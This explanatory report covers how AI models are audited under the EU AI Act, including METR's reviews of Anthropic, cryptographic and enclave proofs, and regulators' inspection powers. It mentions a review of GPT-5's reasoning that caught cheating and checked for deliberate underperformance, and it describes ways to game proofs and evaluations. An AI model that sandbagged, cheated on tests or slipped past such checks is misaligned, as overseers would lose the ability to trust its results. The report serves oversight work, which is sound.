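Evaluators have gained some access beyond a model's inputs and outputs. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of the model's written reasoning helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Because those answers came from OpenAI itself, part of the evaluation still depended on trusting the company.

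Published weights would give everyone white-box access but nothing more, so they are much better evidence about a model's behaviour than about its history. If M4's provider released the weights, the software firm could test M4 without showing its CVs to the provider, and could run the membership tests that need M4's probabilities. The firm still couldn't establish whether the provider had respected copyright opt-outs, find out about unfavourable internal tests, or see which filters the provider applies to the model on its own service.

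### Certificates, security reports and evaluations

A provider asked for an audit might send documents it already has. Suppliers offer at least three quite different products as independent assurance.

| Product | What the examiner looks at | What it attests | Value for a claim under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Policies, responsibilities, risk procedures and samples of records, within a defined scope | The company runs an AI management system that meets the standard | Background evidence of orderly procedures |
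| SOC 2 report | Controls over security and, optionally, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy | The company designed suitable controls (Type 1), and they also worked over a period (Type 2) | Some support on cybersecurity and data protection |
| Evaluation of a model | The behaviour of a named version, sometimes with company records | The results of particular tests at a particular time | Direct evidence on the points tested |

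ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certification body checks that the company has assigned responsibilities, assesses its risks and corrects its mistakes. A company could be certified without testing for hiring bias, provided it followed a sound procedure for deciding whether to test. The scope of the certificate also matters to a buyer, because it might cover the company's customer-support products but not the team that trains its models.

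In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls. The report can help the software firm judge whether applicants' CVs are safe on the model provider's servers. It would not help with Article 10 or most of Article 9, because a model can rank women too low even when it runs on secure servers.

An evaluation comes closest to what the firm needs if it covers M4-June and tests something relevant to recruitment. Even then, the firm must test its own tool.

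None of these products brings the presumption of conformity that comes with harmonised standards or with the common specifications the Commission can adopt to fill gaps. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the Act.

### Who carries out the conformity assessment

From December 2027, the CV-screening tool will need a conformity assessment before it goes on the market. The software firm will do this assessment itself, without an external auditor. Article 43 prescribes this procedure, called internal control, for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, education and access to essential services.

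Under Annex VI, the firm verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the high-risk requirements, and verifies that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking. The text that Osborne Clarke reproduces describes this marking as one by which "a provider indicates" conformity, so it does not by itself show outside approval, though an employer might read it that way.

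Self-assessment makes practical sense because the software firm knows its tool better than an inspector would, and there may not be enough competent inspectors for every recruitment product in Europe. The firm can also face fines if its declaration is wrong. With a closed model, however, the firm only partly knows what it is assessing. If M4's documentation contains an error, the firm can copy the error into its own documentation, check its development process against that documentation, and find that everything matches.

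Outside assessors, called notified bodies, mainly assess systems in one area of Annex III, biometrics, and some regulated products such as medical devices. The provider of a biometric system may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it must use a notified body.

Imagine a company that sells shops a camera system which sends images to M4 and infers customers' emotions. Under Annex VII, the notified body examines the company's quality management system and technical documentation. Where relevant and necessary, it receives full access to the training, validation and testing data. It can ask for more tests, and if the company's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out suitable tests itself. It can also see the trained model, including its parameters, under three conditions:

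- the access is necessary to assess conformity;
- the body has exhausted all other reasonable means, and they have proved insufficient;
- the body gives reasons for its request.

Even then, the access remains subject to the law on intellectual property and trade secrets. And the camera company can't hand over M4's weights, because it doesn't have them. The notified body may therefore be unable to use its right of access unless the company has secured the cooperation of M4's provider, perhaps in the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires. Similarly, if the training data is unsuitable, Annex VII requires the applicant to retrain the system before it applies again, which the camera company can't do with somebody else's model.

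The notified body still has leverage, because it can refuse the certificate. If several notified bodies refused to certify systems built on M4 for lack of evidence, M4's provider would have to choose between disclosing that evidence and losing those customers. A more lenient body could accept black-box tests and the provider's documentation, but it would then know little more about M4 than the applicant.

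Harmonised standards could narrow the differences between assessors by specifying what evidence is sufficient. But following a standard creates a presumption of conformity only after its reference appears in the Official Journal, and only for the requirements it covers. A firm that followed the quality management standard, the only one published by October 2026, could therefore complete the first step of Annex VI with confidence and still have no agreed measure of whether its tool is accurate enough or its data good enough.

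### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

The Act does not require an outside audit of general-purpose models. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, but providers may do this internally. The Code of Practice goes further in its safety and security chapter, which the European Commission notes concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

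Signatories agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect confidential information. The two exceptions are when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable reference model, and when the provider can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, the provider must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

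After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning, and a version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too.

Both exceptions are reasonable, because retesting a minor update from scratch would waste scarce expertise and a provider can't hire evaluators if none are available. But the provider makes the first judgement about whether an exception applies, and a customer who knows only that the provider signed the Code can't tell whether anyone outside the company tested the model.

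The rules also do little to help a recruitment firm. Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An evaluator could therefore follow the Code fully without testing M4 on any CVs. The AI Office receives the detailed results, while the public receives at most a summary.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how deeply an auditor has looked. They range from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The proposal covers whole organisations as well as individual models and calls for deep and secure access to non-public information.

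Such levels would help customers, because "independently evaluated" can currently mean almost anything. Customers would still need to know what the auditor tested. A thorough audit of M4's protection against misuse by bioterrorists would deserve a high level but would not cover M4's treatment of job applicants.

### A case: METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's work with Anthropic shows what an evaluator can learn from deep access and how little of it the public may see. On 5 November 2026, METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report and a broader assessment of how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Neither was an audit under the AI Act, and neither concerned training data or bias. But METR could compare a developer's public statement with the private evidence behind it, which a customer can't do.

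The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a related threshold. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

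*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

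Anthropic's public statement about that indicator was literally true, since the estimate of 1.97 was below the threshold of 2. A customer with a warranty that the report was accurate would probably have had no claim. METR found the problem because it could see how close the estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain Anthropic was about it.

METR had unusually broad access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's own list, which also includes training metrics and forecasts for a future model.

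Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. This was almost the reverse of a black-box audit, in which the evaluator can only query the model. It suited a question about the pace of research, but METR had to rely on scores that Anthropic produced. Anthropic could also decline individual requests, and midway through the work it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities research.

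METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public saw much less than METR did. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose that a redaction mattered but not what it concealed, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

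METR had much less access in its other work on Anthropic's models that autumn. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from the company and ran a few tests of its own. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal report.

| METR's work | What METR could examine | Anthropic's control over the text |
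|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and one interview; ten business days of API access | Could review and edit METR's draft; METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Could veto publication or redact any part, but redacted nothing |
| Automated R&D, November 2026 | The private risk report, extensive internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the most informative evidence |

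A customer who read only that METR had "independently reviewed" Anthropic's work could not tell which of these reviews had taken place. The amount of redaction is also a poor guide to a review's quality, because the review with no redactions had a much narrower basis than the most heavily redacted one.

### Independence, payment, secrecy and cost

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw from evaluating these companies. Anthropic can also revoke any authority METR has over it.

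METR's November review partly answers doubts about evaluators' independence, since METR published a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic. METR took no payment for the wider assessment, although Anthropic provided free access to its models. Bot Mutiny adds that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR disclosed all this itself, which helps readers judge the risk of bias but doesn't remove it. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access, so even an unpaid evaluator can depend on the company it evaluates.

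Some evaluators take payment from the companies they evaluate. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for this, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published the following month, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

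In other fields, companies commonly pay those who examine them, including financial auditors and notified bodies. Financial auditors work under professional rules and can face legal liability, and national authorities designate and monitor notified bodies. Evaluators of frontier models currently risk little besides their reputation. If a shared fund paid evaluators, a developer could not reward a favourable one with more work, but someone would still have to allocate the money and compel developers to grant access.

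An audit also has to protect the developer's trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as interfaces that let auditors analyse a model without copying it and secure rooms for sensitive work. These safeguards protect information while the auditor examines it, but they don't determine what the auditor may publish.

Better publication terms are possible. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that under an arrangement announced in October, six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their publications and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.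 Redactions can also be limited in practice. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

A second auditor could check the evidence redacted from the first auditor's report and state only whether it supports the report's conclusion. The evidence could stay confidential, and readers would no longer depend on one organisation's judgement. The Commission can appoint its own experts, so it would not need the developer's goodwill.

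Deep audits are expensive. METR's eleven weeks amount to about 27 person-weeks of work on a single subject. At an assumed €2,000 per person per day, similar work on M4 would cost about €275,000, nearly seven times what the software firm pays for M4 in a year. Split among 5,000 business customers, that would be €55 each. It therefore makes far more sense for the provider or a group of customers to commission one audit than for each customer to send its own auditor. However, a shared audit can't cover every customer's use, and recruitment firms would have to compete with other customers to have their questions included.

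### What a customer can infer from a summary

A summary of an audit can be accurate and still leave out what a customer most needs to know. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative answer. METR accepted the conclusion partly because of evidence that emerged later. A customer told only that an independent evaluator agreed the risk was very low would wrongly conclude that Anthropic's report had passed.

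Readers can also read too much into redactions. Mowshowitz infers from the November assessment that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration. But METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a customer who can't see it should not assume that it counts for or against acceleration.

The number of audits behind a published summary also matters. Suppose 20 of 100 model providers have a serious problem, and an auditor misses such a problem 20% of the time but never raises a false alarm. If each provider commissions one audit, 84 receive a clean report, and four of those reports, or about 5%, are wrong.

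Now suppose that each provider can commission up to three audits and publish only a clean one. The chance that at least one of three auditors misses a problem is:

1 − 0.8^3 ≈ 49%

About ten of the 20 troubled providers would then get a clean report, and about 11% of all published clean reports would be wrong. The increase would be smaller if the auditors tended to miss the same problems, as they might if they all saw the same selection of data.

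If every provider commissions one audit and vetoes publication of a bad result, there are still 84 clean reports, and four are still wrong. But the veto makes a missing report harder to interpret, because a customer can't tell whether the provider failed an audit or never had one. It may also encourage the auditor to soften the wording so that the provider allows publication.

An employer has even less access to the evidence than the software firm. If its supplier's brochure advertises the tool as using "an independently audited model", the employer can infer very little until it knows which version was audited, what the audit covered and when it was done.

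The auditor of M4's bias tests spends two weeks with the provider, then reports to the software firm in one page that the provider's employment tests of M4-June showed no significant difference between men and women. The firm asks who chose the tests, how many CVs they used, and whether the provider removed anything from the page. The auditor replies that it saw the provider's full list of employment tests and that the main one used 800 pairs of CVs, enough to detect a gap of about three percentage points under the firm's earlier assumptions. The provider has redacted one result concerning age, which the auditor may not describe except to say that it was relevant to recruitment. The firm prepares several hundred pairs of CVs that differ only in graduation dates and runs them through its own tool.

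## Cryptographic and hardware proofs about hidden models

The software firm can't see the evidence behind the auditor's one-page report on M4, so it has to trust the report. Cryptographic and hardware proofs could replace some of that trust. They are meant to let a model provider convince an outsider that a statement about its model is true without revealing the model.

### Commitments

A commitment is a short published code that identifies a file without revealing its contents. M4's provider could compute such a code, called a hash, from the weights of M4-June and publish it on the day of release. No one could practically construct a different file with the same hash. If the provider later proved something about a model, outsiders could tell whether that model was M4-June.

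The provider could publish a separate code for each training document, computed after mixing random characters into the document. Without the random characters, anyone who had the full text of a CV could compute its code and look for it in the list. This would show with certainty whether the CV was in the training data, but it would also expose the people in the data.

A provider can commit cryptographically to a biased model or a pirated library as easily as to a good one, so it also has to prove something about the contents.

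### A zero-knowledge audit

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation on secret inputs gave a particular result, and reveals nothing else about those inputs. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built a protocol called ZkAudit from such proofs:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to each training example.
2. It uses random numbers from a public source to set the order of training.
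3. It trains the model and proves, batch by batch, that the new weights follow from the old weights and the committed examples.
4. It publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. An outsider proposes an audit, written as a program that takes the data or the weights as its input.
6. The developer runs the program in private, then publishes the output and a proof that it ran this program on the committed data and weights.

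Anyone can check each proof afterwards in about ten milliseconds. The checker learns the output and the model's architecture, but not its weights or data.

Such a short check is possible because the developer expresses the whole computation as equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. The developer first commits to its polynomials, and then a random process picks the point at which to compare them. If *d* is one million and there are 2^124 possible points, the chance that a false equation passes is at most:

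10^6 / 2^124 ≈ 5 × 10^−32

The developer also mixes in random values, so the numbers it reveals at that point give away nothing about the weights.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried several audits on small models. Checking 1,020 training images of flowers for similarity to a copyright holder's work cost $108. Estimating how highly a film recommender ranked a given film, to within one percentage point, cost $10.59. An audit that required training the recommender twice cost $8,456.

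M4's provider could use the same method to support its statement about CVs. Suppose M4's training set has ten billion documents, and a proven run of a CV detector costs ten cents per document. Checking them all would cost $1 billion, but checking 3,000, chosen at random after the provider had committed to the data, would cost $300. If none was a CV, the firm could be 95% confident that CVs made up no more than 0.1% of the training set, which could still mean ten million CVs.

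The provider would also have to prove that M4 was trained on the committed documents and nothing else. ZkAudit does this by proving every training step, but it allows training to start from a public pre-trained model. In that case the proof does not cover the data used to train the earlier model.

### An audit inside a protected chip

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer that isolates a program and encrypts its memory. Even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter the program or its data while it runs. The hardware can sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the code loaded in the enclave.

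Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves for audits in which neither side trusts the other. This suits the software firm well, because M4's provider won't hand over its weights and the firm would rather not send the provider its 2,000 unpublished CVs. The audit would go like this:

1. The enclave starts from a publicly known software image, creates an encryption key, and signs a statement identifying both.
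2. The provider and the firm check the signature. The provider then uploads M4 in encrypted form, and the firm does the same with its CVs and scoring program.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result.
4. It signs a record that links the result to the hashes of the model, the program and the CVs. The record goes into a public log.
5. When the provider later serves M4 from an enclave, that enclave checks that the model's hash matches the log and signs each reply.

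The last step would connect the audited model to the one that scores real applicants, which an ordinary audit report can't do.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters on Amazon's Nitro enclaves. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU), and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. Most of the difference arose because the enclaves had no GPU. Newer GPUs have their own protected modes, and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites a throughput loss of only 2.9% to 15.4% on Nvidia's H100.

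The hardware is the weak point, because anyone who extracted the chip's signing key could sign a false result that nobody could tell from a true one. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on enclaves, and their design requires everyone to trust the hardware vendor. Repeating the audit on chips from different makers would force a forger to break all of them, but then a single broken chip could leak the weights or the CVs.

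Someone also has to decide which code to trust. In a design Anthropic has described, a key server releases decryption keys only to machines that have proved what code they are running, and whoever runs the server decides which code is acceptable. Anthropic is exploring versions in which other parties check the code and run their own key servers.

### Checking a training record

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) define a proof of training data as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. They look for proofs that fit the way developers already train large models.

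A verifier could check a training run using a log. The developer would save copies of the weights at intervals and record the documents, their order and the settings used in each interval. The verifier would pick a few intervals, repeat the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and compare the result with the next saved copy. The two would match only approximately, because GPUs can round numbers differently between runs, and a dishonest developer could exploit the difference.

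Choi and colleagues describe two checks that make a训training log harder to fake. First, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, so it can't later search for choices that make a false log look right. The second check works because models tend to overfit temporarily to data they have just seen. If the log puts a batch of nurses' CVs in a certain interval, the model should predict those CVs unusually well immediately afterwards. If it doesn't, the entry is probably false. In experiments, these procedures caught a wide variety of attacks, including every known attack on an earlier family of schemes called proof-of-learning.

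A few documents missing from the log would probably be harder to detect. The verifier wouldn't know which texts to test, and the documents' effect on the weights could be smaller than the rounding differences. The verifier needs the data and the weights to repeat any training, so this job would suit an auditor or authority better than a customer.

### How close the proofs are to frontier scale

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that this model produced a given reply. By November 2026, researchers had used it to prove that replies came from a model with 400 billion parameters. In April of that year, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) had described zero-knowledge proofs as computationally prohibitive for models with tens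 of billions of parameters.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that handles longer texts and proves every token of a reply, where the reply stops, and the random choices behind it. FlashProve checks only one token by default and does not check random choices. However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so Solberg intends the system for open-weight models.

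*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves the result of a test on a committed model, not the training itself, although its title includes "proof of training".

| System | Largest model | What it proves | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit (2024) | Small image classifiers and recommenders | Training steps and an agreed audit | 47.5 to 328 seconds for a training step on one image |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | A model's computation on one input | 803 seconds |
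| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 13 billion | A test of a committed model | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, after about half an hour to commit |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | A whole reply, without hiding the weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens; 41 to 50 times the cost of computing them |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion, of which about 17 billion are active for each token | One token by default | About 110 tokens per second; 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary use |

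M4 has more than a trillion parameters, a few times as many as the 400-billion-parameter model used with FlashProve. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that committing to the smaller model took 39 minutes and that the commitment covers about 16 million requests. Each proof is about 19 MB, and a customer can check one in 17 seconds without a GPU.

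At this overhead, a provider could not prove every reply, because it would need more than 70 times as much hardware. Proving one reply in a hundred would still nearly double its computing bill. Proofs on request are much cheaper. If M4 were as small as the models Solberg tested and its weights were open, the firm could get proofs for all 2,000 of its test CVs for $128, at Sable's estimated 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) similarly recommends zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand and enclaves or sampling for continuous high-volume use.

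Text length is another obstacle. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports a limit of 1,024 tokens per request, so a 1,000-token CV would leave almost no room for the job description and the firm's instructions. Sable, however, has produced proofs for texts of up to 16,384 tokens.

Proofs of training are much further from frontier scale. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, calls training substantially harder to prove than use because training is long, often random and far more complex. Even at FlashProve's overhead, proving a training run that used €50 million of computing would cost another €3.6 billion. Training is easier to prove for simpler models. The survey cites Confidential-PROFITT, which keeps a decision tree and its data secret while proving that the developer trained the tree under fairness constraints. A firm that ranked applicants with a decision tree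 instead of a language model could consider a similar proof.

### Whether the model in the proof is the model in use

FlashProve and Sable replace the original model with a version that calculates in whole numbers, because ordinary rounding can vary between runs and a proof needs an exact calculation. These replacements don't always match the original. On one standard set of texts, Sable's version of a 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version differed from the original at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another.

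If M4's provider served the original model but generated proofs about the whole-number version, the firm could hold a valid proof for a score that no applicant received. To prevent this, the provider would have to serve the whole-number version, and the firm would have to test that version for accuracy and bias.

Song's FlashProve-Next tries to avoid the problem by leaving the served model unchanged and checking random parts of its computation, within the limits of normal rounding. It also commits the provider to its hidden instructions. So far Song has produced proofs only for small models. Proving the computation of a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 103 times as long as running it.

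Spot checks also allow some cheating. Under Song's default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. That might be acceptable for an essay, because a provider that used a cheaper model would normally use it for the whole reply. But in a CV-screening tool, changing one token can lower a candidate's score from 8 to 3. Stricter settings would help, but reducing the tolerance from a half to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work, and a single changed token in a long reply could still go undetected.

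FlashProve's narrower check may be more useful for a tool like this. If the firm set up M4 to output the score first, as a single token, and always to choose the most likely token, a proof of that token would cover the score.

A provider might also commit to a poor model from the start. Song describes research on "hollow" models, which have the published architecture of a large model but weights that make much of the computation trivial. Every reply from such a model would come with a valid proof. The firm would therefore need to run its own tests on the committed model before relying on later proofs that the provider was still using it.

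### What customers can buy

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) names Phala, NEAR AI and Venice as companies that already offer access to models in enclaves, mainly to keep customers' prompts private. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing such a service. Before relying on one for evidence about M4, the firm would need to confirm that the signed statement identifies the model's weights as well as the software around them.

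As a reason for caution, Miller also describes how a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. The marketplace OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs models only in enclaves.

Zero-knowledge proofs are at an earlier stage. Anthropic released FlashProve as a research prototype and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, not on Claude. Its developers have proved the protocol's main properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but according to Pogorelec they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Attestable, a start-up unrelated to *Attestable Audits*, launched in August 2026 with $20 million. The start-up called its benchmarks alpha results and had a limit of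 16,000 tokens.

### What the proofs could settle about M4

The table applies these tools to the facts about M4 that the firm could not establish by testing.

| Hidden fact | What a proof could settle | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the training data | The share of CVs in a random sample of committed documents | Whether M4 was trained only on those documents, since nobody can yet prove training at this scale |
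| Filtering, and the answers the provider rewarded | That a particular filter ran on particular files, if the provider ran it in an enclave | Whether the filter was any good; anything the provider did outside the enclave |
| Failures the provider found | The result of a new test on the firm's own CVs | The results of the provider's earlier tests |
| Weights, filters and instructions behind a score | Which committed weights produced the score, and which filters and instructions if the proof covers them | Little, if the proof covers the served system |
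| Manipulation of the model | That nobody has changed the weights since the commitment | Whether someone had already manipulated them |
| Faults other customers reported | Nothing | Everything |

Scores are the most promising entry, because the firm could use a signed or proven reply to check whether the weights had changed on the night its results for foreign degrees collapsed. The third entry could help with the age result that the provider removed from the auditor's report. The firm could run its own pairs of CVs on M4 in an enclave without showing them to the provider, though it still couldn't see the removed result.

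A proof covers only the program that the parties chose. If the CV detector recognised only English CVs, it would miss every German one, even with a perfect proof. An enclave could correctly certify that M4 treats men and women alike on 500 CVs even if the test left out career breaks. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that ZkAudit does not protect against manipulated training data.

Proofs also show little about whether a provider obtained its data lawfully, because a pirated copy of a text can be identical to a purchased one. The provider could commit to its licences and purchase records too, but someone would still have to check that they were genuine and covered AI training.

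### How a proof would fit into the Act

A hash, the simplest of these tools, can already serve as the evidence of authenticity that the Code of Practice's Model Documentation Form requires for a downloadable model. More elaborate proofs are not yet part of the existing procedures, and they would bring a presumption of conformity only if a harmonised standard or common specification covered them.

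The software firm could include a signed test result in its technical documentation as evidence of accuracy. It would still have to explain why the test was suitable and describe how it built the tool.

An enclave might be especially useful to a notified body assessing a biometric system, because the body must try other means of assessment before it may see the model's parameters. According to Razzaq, Anthropic also envisions regulators using the technique to enforce a rule that companies serve only approved models. The Act does not require such approval for general-purpose models, so a European authority would more likely use the technique to confirm that a provider was serving the model it had documented.

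The firm asks M4's provider for an enclave test and a published hash of each version's weights. The provider declines the test for now, because its servers aren't set up for it, but agrees to publish the hashes. The firm can't check the hashes itself, but an auditor who returns to the provider next year can use them to tell whether the weights behind the name M4-June are still the ones from the first audit.

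## What regulators can inspect, and what reaches deployers

The software firm could not force M4's provider to accept the enclave test, but the European Commission can. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from the provider of any general-purpose model, examine the model, order changes and impose fines. Its AI Office does most of this work.

### From a request to a fine

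An investigation will normally start with documents.

| Article | What the Commission may do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand the documentation the Act requires, and further information | When it needs them to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, itself or through outside experts | When the documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks |
| 93 | Require the provider to comply, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | When necessary and appropriate; for risk reduction, after an evaluation has raised serious concern |
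| 101 | Fine the provider | When the provider, intentionally or negligently, breaks the rules, gives a false answer or none, refuses access, or ignores a required measure |

A request under Article 91 can cover the fuller technical file that downstream providers never receive. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, each request must state its purpose, its deadline and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible for what they write.

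A provider therefore has more reason to be careful with the Commission than with a customer. If M4's provider wrongly tells the software firm that it removed "most" CVs from its user data, the firm can recover at most the €40,000 it paid that year. If it tells the Commission the same thing, it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, none of which would go to customers.

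The AI Office must consult the AI Board before evaluating a general-purpose model and must have one of two grounds, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It may evaluate any such model if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance. If the model has systemic risk, it may also evaluate it to investigate that risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert needs a simple majority of the panel, while a third of the members can authorise a proposal that the Commission request information.

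For the CV-screening tool, compliance is a more promising ground for testing M4 than systemic risk. The Office could test the model if the documents left it unclear whether M4's provider had properly described its limitations. Hiring discrimination fits less easily under systemic risk because, although the Act's definition mentions fundamental rights, discrimination is not among the four risks that every signatory of the Code of Practice must examine.

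The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. It has five years from the end of an infringement to impose the fine. Investigative steps restart that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years, so a finding about M4 could come long after employers had stopped using it.

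If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an infringement seems likely at first sight, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. The software firm could then lose M4 with little warning, so it has good reason to test a second model in advance.

### What inspectors can examine

When the Commission demands access to a model, its decision must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. It can also set minimum speeds, so that a provider can't frustrate an evaluation with a slow connection. The access may include:

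- the interface that customers use;
- source code and weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use;
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

Private auditors get this much access only if the developer agrees. With this access, inspectors could settle several questions about M4 that the software firm can't. They could switch off a filter and rerun the same CVs, check which weights are served under the name M4-June, and look for employment tests that the provider never mentioned.

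The list doesn't name training data, and a provider could argue that the data is not part of the "model" to which Article 92 gives access. But the Regulation covers whatever the provider's employees can access, and some of them can presumably open the data. The Commission could also ask for a sample, or for counts of certain kinds of document, as additional information under Article 91. It would have to show that the information was necessary to assess compliance, which should be easier if it asks whether the filter ran on all the user data than if it asks for the training set itself.

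The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that could track the inspectors, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise the provider could read the inspectors' test questions and train its next model to answer them well.

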